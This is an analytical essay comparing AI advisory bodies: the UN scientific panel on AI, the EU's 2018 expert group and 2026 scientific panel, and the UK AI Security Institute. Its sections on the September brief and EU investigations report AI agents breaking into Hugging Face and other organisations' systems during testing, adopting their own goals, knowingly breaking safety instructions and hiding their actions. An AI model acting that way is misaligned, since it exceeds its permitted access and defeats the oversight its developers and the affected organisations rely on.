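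Many states also cared about who would run the secretariat. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that states did not want it in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*), but it was placed there. Developing countries did better on other points, as one co-chair must come from a developing country and the resolution encourages donors to pay for travel by participants from poorer countries.

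### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. That is about 65 applicants for each of the 40 places. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the UN's digital technology office had reviewed the candidates with UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026 and their three-year terms began on 12 February, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* records. Governments therefore had about a week to examine the list.

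The resolution required Guterres to weigh expertise, disciplines, regions and gender, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. This produced a much broader group than the one that wrote the International AI Safety Report. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, eight of them African. But members are counted by nationality, which understates the role of universities in rich countries. For example, Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, works at Carnegie Mellon, and Aleksandra Korolova, listed under Latvia, works at Princeton.

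The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Ukraine and Tunisia abstaining. Euronews (2026) reported that the US government called the panel an overreach by the UN. The US representative said that Washington "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members.

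The complaint about transparency has some merit. The UN's published account lists the selection criteria but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them or identify which members governments had nominated. The complaint about authoritarian influence is weaker. Only four of the 40 members come from China, Russia and Iran, and none of those governments can hold up a sentence in the panel's reports. They could do so at the IPCC, whose approval procedure the United States accepted for decades.

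Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying that the expert's job managing a leading state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could register its objection only by abstaining on the other 39 as well. Under the March draft, states would have elected a committee, so they might have been able to reject individuals, but they would probably also have traded votes for seats, as they do in other UN elections.

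The UN allowed company employees on its panel, whereas Bengio had tried to exclude them from the interim AI Safety Report. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identified a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory among the members. Other members also work for companies, including Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at the business software company Salesforce. Company employees know how companies develop models, and they are a minority of the 40 members, so they cannot outvote the rest. But the panel's size offers less protection if one of them drafts the passage on developers' safety tests.

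### What the panel may study

The panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It has no power to test models or to require companies to hand over data. It must publish one summary report a year, in time for the Global Dialogue. It may also issue shorter thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, which gives it some independence in setting its agenda because no government has to request them.

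The resolution also keeps the panel out of military matters. This exclusion is awkward for biological weapons, because the same model could help an army or a terrorist. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated malicious uses of biology and chemistry in the military domain as outside its mandate and discussed only non-state groups. A government that wants to know whether AI is making state weapons programmes more dangerous will need advice from another source.

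Members may write reports that are relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. They have not followed this rule strictly. They wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are a change that "demands action", and that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems. They also suggested that the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help pay for AI development in poorer countries, and called a UN-based forum "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers. McNeil (2026) criticises the support for the fund in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*.

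Both suggestions are cautious, and members from countries without AI companies may simply agree with them. But both would also give a larger role to the UN, which created the panel. If the panel published its drafts, anyone could check whether each suggestion came from a member or from a UN official.

### Who the drafters answer to

Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, coordinates the panel's secretariat. He also heads the digital technology office, which helped review the candidates. The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat, nine of whom, including Gill, handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications.

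Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research arm, helped with the drafting. According to a footnote, they answer to the panel on the content and language of the text, and to their university on administrative matters. This is a good rule. MAFF's officials had no such rule and neither, as far as Britain's published procedures show, did the staff of the International AI Safety Report. Under it, the MAFF official who removed the alarming sentences from SEAC's paper on beef would have needed the members' agreement.

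The rule does not mention the nine rapporteurs, who come from five other parts of the UN system. Rapporteurs usually write up a group's discussions, which gives them some influence over what its members remember agreeing to. Three of the rapporteurs work for UNESCO, which has its own recommendation on AI ethics to promote. There is little sign that they promoted it successfully, since one of the main criticisms of the report is that it did not build on the recommendation.

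The panel's funding is a weaker point. The resolution asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary donations, which the UN must make public. When reporters asked how a UN short of money would pay for the panel, he said he expected to find the funding, according to a United Nations transcript. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, have since contributed money, staff or services. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without them. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, doesn't depend on donors in this way.

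### What "broad consensus" can conceal

Neither governments nor UN officials approve the panel's findings. The members also promise, as UN "experts on mission", not to accept instructions from any government. In these respects they are freer than the IPCC's authors, who need governments to approve their summary line by line. But without that approval, no government has committed itself to anything in the panel's text.

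The members have not explained how they settle disagreements. Oweke points out that the resolution sets no process for adopting rules of procedure, unlike the founding arrangements of the IPCC and of IPBES, the biodiversity panel. Instead, the preliminary report has a disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point.

The same disclaimer could describe very different situations. Suppose the report makes 200 claims, 10 of them about losing control of AI, and 20 of the 40 members reject those 10 but accept the rest. Every member then agrees with at least 95 percent of the report, so the members can truthfully call it a broad consensus, even though half of them reject everything it says about loss of control. If those 20 members each rejected a different handful of claims instead, the report would carry the same disclaimer, but almost every member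 would accept each claim.

The panel describes documenting disagreements as part of its job, and it did this best for economic forecasts. Some researchers expect AI to raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 1 percent over ten years. Others expect it to raise GDP by 5 to 7 percent over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also explains why forecasters differ. In one large survey, they disagreed mostly about how the economy would absorb AI and only a little about how fast AI would advance.

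The panel's account of jobs is less careful. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In one chapter, the members call this difference evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. They may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers and the Danish one does not, so the results could differ even if the two countries were identical. Near the end of the report, they write that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about AI's effects on the labour market.

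The panel also made a stronger claim about elections in one place than in another. It first refers to documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes", but fifteen pages later it acknowledges that experts disagree about the examples. *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*, published by The Sociable, a minor technology news site, pointed out that the article cited for the first claim found no measurable effect on the outcome of any election.

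The UN panel's most important omission is that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, a wide split that the International AI Safety Report had recorded. The panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as systems become more autonomous, and that reliable methods of control are lacking. Its 40 members are so varied that it would be surprising if they all agreed. Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel, so his views cannot explain why only the report mentioned the disagreement. The most likely explanation is that the panel lacked time.

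The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of Bengio's report at least five times, including for the "evidence dilemma", so a ministry that receives the same warning from both reports should not count it as two independent findings.

Many governments may read only the executive summary of the *Preliminary Report* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's website has the summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Readers who rely on the Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish translations learn that AI may help novices to misuse biotechnology. They miss a caveat in the last chapter, that the extent of the risk of deliberately caused pandemics is still poorly understood. Ministers left out the second half of Southwood's warning about BSE, but the panel itself left this caveat out of its summary.

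### Three months of work

The members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online before publishing their text on 1 July. They called it preliminary and left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

The panel's haste shows in its mistakes. The disclaimer refers to the members' "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where they presumably meant "unanimous". They say security fixes for the Firefox browser surged 1,000 percent, but a rise from 20 or 30 a month to 423 is at least 1,300 percent. These mistakes are harmless, but one about productivity could do harm. In the main text, a survey's median forecast is that AI will add about 1.2 percent a year to productivity growth by 2030, while in a footnote 1.2 percent is the forecast for productivity growth from all causes. American productivity of this kind has grown by a little under 1 percent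 a year in recent decades, so AI would either more than double the growth rate or barely change it, depending on which version is right.

Outside reviewers would probably have caught most of this, but waiting for them would have meant missing the first Global Dialogue on 6 July, where governments expected a text. This is the usual trade-off between speed and review, and labelling the report preliminary was a reasonable way to handle it. The same reason will not justify skipping outside review of the 2027 report.

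### The dispute over independence

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either industry or governments. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel, but wanted readers to have enough information to judge. They disclose that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that first recommended creating the panel, and that the site that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors.

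The UN states that it does not review or approve the findings of its scientific panel on AI. At least formally, then, governments do not filter the panel's text as they do the IPCC's.

Their complaint about money and interests is stronger. The UN named the donors but did not disclose the amounts, the conditions or how much of the support was in cash. Members must declare their financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and keep the declarations up to date, but the UN has not published the declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The Umeå group wanted the UN to publish the declarations and to have a committee that could exclude members from particular topics. Since the declarations already exist, publishing them would cost the UN almost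 nothing, though some members might object or leave.

They also noticed that the panel warns against relying on companies' tests of their own models but relies on such evidence for its own claims about AI's abilities. This is partly because its mandate limits it to existing research, and companies produce so much of the research in this field that the panel has little else to cite on the newest models. Its section on hacking, for example, depends heavily on what Anthropic published about its Mythos model. The panel could at least state who produced each figure and which ones outsiders have reproduced.

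The critics were less convincing about priorities when they wrote that the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and says much less about the everyday harms of existing systems. Most of the report's seven chapters of findings concern other matters, such as schools and health care, jobs, human rights, and children. But the critics are right that the members concentrated on general-purpose AI and did not explain how they chose or ranked their topics. Their choice of topics matters more because Bengio's team had narrowed its own 2026 report partly so that the UN panel could cover the rest.

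A separate criticism concerns the panel's definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objects that it describes systems that perceive, learn and act, but leaves out the people who build them. Definitions do shape what readers blame, but elsewhere the panel's members state plainly that private firms make many decisions about safeguards and release internally, and that developers' choices determine how persuasive a model is.

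The question of members' interests came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

One tie of this kind was already public. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that started in 2025 with nearly $30 million from donors who included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn had led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was a nonprofit laboratory. It isn't obvious which way such a tie would push someone. An investor in Anthropic might gain if governments required expensive safeguards that smaller rivals couldn't afford, and lose if governments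 stopped companies from training larger models. The American studies of drug committees measured direct payments from companies, so they provide little evidence about money given through a philanthropist.

Bengio's links to the British government raise a similar problem. In the blog post *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) notes that Britain gave notice in April 2025 of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was his role as chair of the International AI Safety Report. He also joined the advisory board of a British programme that funds research on AI alignment, and leads a project that the programme funds. Kahl argues that officials may have handled each role properly while nobody checked how they fit together. The UN panel adds another role. Many of the most qualified people in a small field will have overlapping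 roles like these, so excluding them all would lose too much expertise. The overlap also strengthens the case for publishing the declarations.

### The September brief and the Geneva meeting

The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covered an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members interpreted the incident in two ways. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

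The brief separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but the members declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. Advice about new risks often mistakes a lack of evidence of danger for evidence of safety, and the panel avoided this mistake within months of the incident. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it when they met in New York that week. The announcement repeats that the secretariat does not direct the panel's science, but omits how many members worked on the brief and whether any disagreed.

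Governments have received the panel's work promptly, but it is hard to tell whether they have used it. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres called the July report a "downpayment" and said it was going to every government that morning. More than 30 panel members were due to attend the Geneva dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations announcement. Officials had five days to read the report before the meeting, so few delegations could have changed their positions because of it.

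The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should be a better test of the panel's influence. The panel will present its annual report there, and the co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. If the agreed priorities match what governments wanted before the report came out, the report probably had little influence.

The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel, and on what terms, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that starts in September 2027. The members' terms run until February 2029, which protects them individually, but governments could close or redesign the panel more than a year earlier. The members will therefore write their first full report for governments that may soon vote on the panel's future.

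## The European Union's expert group of 2018 and scientific panel of 2026

When the UN panel warns about AI, governments can ignore it without giving a reason. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, has given one of its panels slightly more power. In June 2026 it appointed the panel's 60 experts, who can send officials a formal alert about a dangerous AI model and ask them to obtain a company's documents. In 2018 the Commission had set up a group with many members from industry and no legal powers to write ethics guidelines.

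### The red lines of 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from companies, universities, trade associations and campaign groups. Its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. The group worked on the guidelines for nine months, and the Commission released them on 8 April 2019.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives the fullest account of the drafting by a member in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He and a machine-learning researcher from the online retailer Zalando had the job of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, governments scoring their citizens' behaviour, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger writes that the chair first asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members, and others who wanted a more positive document, then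 insisted on removing "red lines" too. The published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead.

Metzinger had lost the argument, so he is not a neutral witness, but others support his main points. Another member, the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl, told the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that industry members had been keen to play down the risks. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, she says that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. She declined to comment. AlgorithmWatch also reports that a section on long-term risks, which Metzinger had helped to write, was cut entirely. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he had helped Metzinger with text the group didn't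 use.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) quotes Bonefeld-Dahl calling the guidelines a breakthrough because they came from such a diverse group. Even Metzinger, who was not proud of them, thought they were the best in the world on the subject. There is also a practical case for the softer wording. The guidelines were voluntary, so a red line would not have stopped anyone, and companies are more likely to use a document that their own representatives have accepted.

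The members could have kept that advantage and still recorded that some of them wanted to ban government scoring of citizens and others did not, along with each side's reasons. Readers of the final text could not tell that anyone had proposed a ban.

There is some evidence from American drug committees that ties to a company can sway an expert's vote. The industry members of the 2018 group did not need to win a vote, because when 52 people have to agree on a text, a determined minority can get a phrase removed by refusing to accept it. Outsiders also could not examine the members' interests. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because these contained personal data.

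### What the AI Act took from the group

Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported that in June 2019 the group recommended that governments regulate AI according to how risky it is. After the Commission published its first response, a policy paper, in February 2020, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

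The EU adopted its main law on AI, the AI Act, in June 2024. It has stricter rules for riskier uses, as the group had recommended, and its preamble recalls the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles. Lawmakers treated Metzinger's three red lines in different ways:

- They banned social scoring, by companies as well as governments.
- They left autonomous weapons alone, because the Act does not cover military uses.
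- They did not ban AI that people cannot control, but they required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks.

Members of the 2018 expert group would not call social scoring a red line even in voluntary guidelines, and five years later it was illegal. Southwood's group had similarly misjudged the ban on cattle brains. Experts who soften their advice to make it acceptable can be wrong about what politicians will accept.

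The guidelines may not have caused the ban. Campaign groups and members of the European Parliament also wanted one, and reports of social credit schemes in China had worried many people.

### Sixty seats

The AI Act also created the scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a limit of 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. At least four fifths must be citizens of an EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of those 30 countries should have between one and three members, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the expertise it needs.

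According to the European Commission's list of members by nationality, every country in the quota except Liechtenstein has at least one member on the scientific panel. Of the 60 seats, 29 went to the first member from each of these countries, 20 to second and third members, and 11 to people from elsewhere, including two Americans, two Canadians and two Britons. The limit for people from elsewhere was 12.

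The quotas probably reduce the panel's expertise. The fourth-best applicant from Germany loses to the only suitable applicant from a small country, and many of the people with experience of frontier models are American or British. But the panel advises on EU law, and national authorities may trust it more if it includes someone from their country.

The selection was also slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until the Commission gained full enforcement powers in August 2026. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026. The panel therefore existed for only two months of the year it was supposed to cover. The UN's panel began about three and a half months after its own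 application deadline.

### Who counts as independent

During their term, members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This broad rule covers a professor who advises a small company that makes software for reading X-rays, as well as an engineer at OpenAI. Members must also declare other interests, including relevant ones of close relatives. The secretariat must publish the declarations, and the Commission has done so. Publishing them is a clear improvement on the 2018 group, and on the UN panel, whose members' declarations remain private.

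The ban still allows members with inside knowledge. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI and know how the company prepared its models for release when they were there, which is hard to learn from published papers. A rule against past employment would have excluded both. The Commission's compromise, which bans current ties and requires members to declare other interests, seems about right for such a small field.

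Some ties to developers are harder to classify. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The regulation refers to the expert's own job or contract, so it does not clearly cover someone whose employer works with a developer. Excluding everyone in that position would remove many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The regulation lets the Commission consider possible conflicts when it assigns work and keep such a member off a particular company's case.

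The rules are less strict about other kinds of interest. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, has led The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. In November 2026 it was one of three groups behind an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully, with fines and the removal of models from the market if necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This doesn't show that Moës would judge a model unfairly, but the conflict rules could tilt the panel towards caution, because they allow members who want strong enforcement and exclude employees of regulated companies. Companies can at least point this out, since the declarations are published.

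Bengio is also a member, so the EU panel's warnings will not be fully independent of those from the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report.

### A separate body for industry

The Commission gave companies seats on a different body, the Advisory Forum, which it appointed on the same day. The Forum has 174 members from universities, campaign groups and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Some EU agencies and the bodies that write technical standards have permanent seats.

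The Forum advises on a wide range of subjects, including standards and practical problems with applying the law, but it cannot issue alerts. In November 2026 its members elected one co-chair for commercial interests, from a Portuguese data company, and one for non-commercial interests, from a digital rights organisation. The AI Office proposed AI companions and AI agents as the topics for discussion, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

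This division avoids the main problem of 2018, when lobbyists and philosophers had to agree on one text about what was ethical. Companies can now explain what a rule would cost them without helping to decide whether a model is dangerous. A Forum this large will probably struggle to agree on anything precise, but the Commission can learn a good deal from the members' disagreements.

### How an alert works

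If several members of the scientific panel learn that a new model can break into hospital computers with very little human help, they can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission. They need reason to suspect either that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it is powerful enough for the law's category of models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

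At least 31 of the 60 members must then support the alert. Because the rule requires a majority of all members, not voting has the same effect as voting no, unless the panel's own procedures treat silence as agreement. An earlier draft set a higher threshold, a qualified majority. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, objected that this could cause deadlock and argued that an alert doesn't automatically lead to action against a company. If the draft had required two thirds, the hospital alert would have needed 40 votes.

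Next, the members send the alert to the AI Office through a secure system, with the facts, their reasons and a contact at the company. The Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives.

The Office can then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself, or require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's national governments. The Commission could also classify the model as having systemic risk, which brings stricter duties.

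However, the Office can also decide not to act on an alert. The binding text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble about alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but this passage is not binding. If the Office decides against using the powers, it must close the alert, and the regulation does not require it to tell the panel, the Board or the public why.

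### How a request for documents works

The panel may need evidence that only the company has. In the hospital example, the members might want the developer's own test results before deciding whether to issue an alert. Getting them takes several steps:

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, and usually two contributors.
2. The rapporteur drafts a request and gets at least 20 of the 60 members to authorise it.
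3. The request has to show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the documents and is not asking for more than necessary.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is justified, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
5. If the Office agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the company.
6. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read them, and only for a limited time.

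Members can start work on an alert by themselves, but only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can ask for documents. If the Commission does not appoint one, members have to rely on evidence from other sources.

At the last step, if three members have read the documents and support an alert, it can pass only if at least 28 others vote for it without having seen the main evidence. The three could summarise what they found, but they must leave out confidential details. The 28 would be in much the same position as the outsiders who could not check EFSA's assessment of glyphosate, except that they would have to vote on the alert.

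The panel also has an easier way to gather evidence. If three members ask, the chair may arrange a hearing with companies, researchers or campaign groups.

| What members want | Members needed | Who decides | What the public must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hearing | 3 | The panel's chair | Who took part and the conclusions |
| A company's documents | 20 | AI Office | Nothing about the request itself |
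| Action after an alert | 31 | AI Office | Not specified |

### What the panel has done so far

The Commission does not appear to have received an alert. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November 2026 and mentions none. That is only moderate evidence, because the secretariat is not clearly required to publish alerts. They are not on the list of what it must publish, which covers the members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, the conclusions of hearings, and the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where these would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts without identifying the model or company, along with a summary of each decision by the Office.

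The panel has already influenced an investigation in a less formal way. In the summer of 2026, besides OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office thought these were insufficient and demanded more. At a special meeting of the panel on 9 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members that the first requests had already gone out.

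After that meeting, the members contributed questions to the Office's requests. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether anyone in the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Because these were the Office's own requests, the members do not seem to have needed the 20 signatures.

Officials used the advice within weeks, which is good evidence of uptake, but the public has learned less. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September. The EU panel discussed loss of control 18 days later, but the Commission's November account describes only the questions it asked and its plans for further work. Officials have a reasonable excuse, because publishing advice during an investigation could help the companies prepare their defence, but that excuse will be weaker once the investigation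 is over.

The incidents also show a limit of the panel's mandate. The models were being tested when they escaped, and Constantin reports that lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the panel could warn the AI Office about a dangerous unreleased model, but the Office might have no power to act.

### Depending on the office it advises

The AI Office is involved at nearly every stage of the panel's work. It supplies the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The members need the secretariat's agreement to adopt their rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation, chooses who leads each task, and decides whose term to renew. The Office judges the panel's alerts and requests for documents.

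Payment also favours the Office's priorities. The Office pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks it has requested, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. A member with a full-time job who is worried about a model therefore has to investigate it without pay.

The Office has reasons to want fewer alerts. Like MAFF, it has two jobs, because it works on AI innovation as well as enforcement, though its responsibility for enforcement is much more explicit. It is also short of staff, and every alert adds to its work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The opposite risk is that the Office will encourage an alert to justify a case it already wants to bring, as MAFF's officials used Southwood's group to get the slaughter policy they wanted.

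But the Commission's officials have less control over the text than MAFF's had. The regulation doesn't let them edit an alert or an opinion, so they can't remove a sentence they dislike, the way officials did with SEAC's paper on beef. They can still influence which questions the panel works on and what happens to its answers.

The members also have some leverage, because 36 people cannot evaluate every important model without outside help. If the Office kept closing well-founded alerts, members could resign, and IPCC authors have found that even threatening to resign can change a negotiation. Confidentiality would probably prevent members from fully explaining why, which would weaken the threat.

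The Office could fix part of this by publishing how many alerts the panel sends it each year and how many it closes without action. These figures would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether the panel's main legal power has any effect.

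## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to any company's documents or models, but its staff have tested many frontier models before release. By comparison, members of the EU's scientific panel need 20 signatures before they can ask officials to obtain a company's documents. The Institute's staff are civil servants who design the tests, run them, write up the results and brief ministers. The experts and the secretariat are therefore the same people, and no outside members have to agree to the text.

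### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, gave it £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. That November, around the time of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its first job was to find ways to test powerful models before companies launched them, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers said this would stop developers "marking their own homework".

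The institute began as part of the science department rather than through an act of Parliament, and ministers can change its name, mandate or leaders by announcement. This has helped it grow quickly. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies would pay them.

Burnham's government reorganised departments in 2026, and it is hard to tell from outside which department now runs the institute. In October the Cabinet Office announced new defences against AI risks in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly with the institute and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. But at the end of November the institute's website still placed it in the science department.

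The institute's links to the prime minister are clearer. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which leads the government's wider work on AI's benefits and dangers. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute with Nate Burnikell, had been Sunak's adviser on AI.

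Leung's two jobs had conflicting aims. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute and also for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government tries to speed up data centre construction. MAFF similarly combined safety with promotion, although there is no sign that Leung's second job changed any finding. She and de Zoete also brought the institute an understanding of how a prime minister's office works, which the leaders of most advisory bodies lack.

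The government also funds the institute, which in 2025 put its funding at about £66 million a year. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government gave no separate figure for the institute.

### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle's department said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also said a new team would study the use of AI for crimes such as fraud.

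The UK government's original plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had listed skewed views and biased advice among the harms the institute should study, alongside misuse and loss of control. The institute was also meant to develop tools for checking whether a model's training data was biased.

Loss of control stayed in the mandate, even though it sounds more like a "safety" concern than a "security" one. Kyle wrote to Parliament in 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and cited Bengio's report. As the House of Lords Library notes, the institute wrote in its December 2025 trends report that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. In 2026 it published a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee, measurements of how fast models are getting better at hacking, and a test of how models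 respond when users ask whether they are talking to an AI. The new name changed the institute's stated priorities more than its published work on frontier models.

There is a reasonable case for dropping research on bias. Universities can use the public version of a chatbot to study whether it gives biased advice, and Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection. Far fewer people can safely test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon. But the decision shows a limit to the institute's independence. Kyle didn't have to alter any findings, because he could tell its experts which questions to stop asking. A later minister who found warnings about loss of control inconvenient could drop that subject in the same way.

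### Access by invitation

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Several leading companies said at Bletchley that they would work with governments on testing, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the institute early access. Access later improved, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

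The public knows little about the terms on which the institute tests companies' models. The memoranda of understanding that the government published with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are statements of intent, and they do not settle how many days the testers get, whether they can examine a model with its safeguards switched off, or what they may publish without the company's consent. The memoranda also cover the government's hopes of using the companies' products in public services, so the state is a prospective customer of the firms whose models it tests.

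In September 2026 this arrangement temporarily failed. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When the Liberal Democrat leader asked about this in Parliament, Burnham replied in general terms that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them. Politico then reported that the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the newest models, after work with the developers and the US government.

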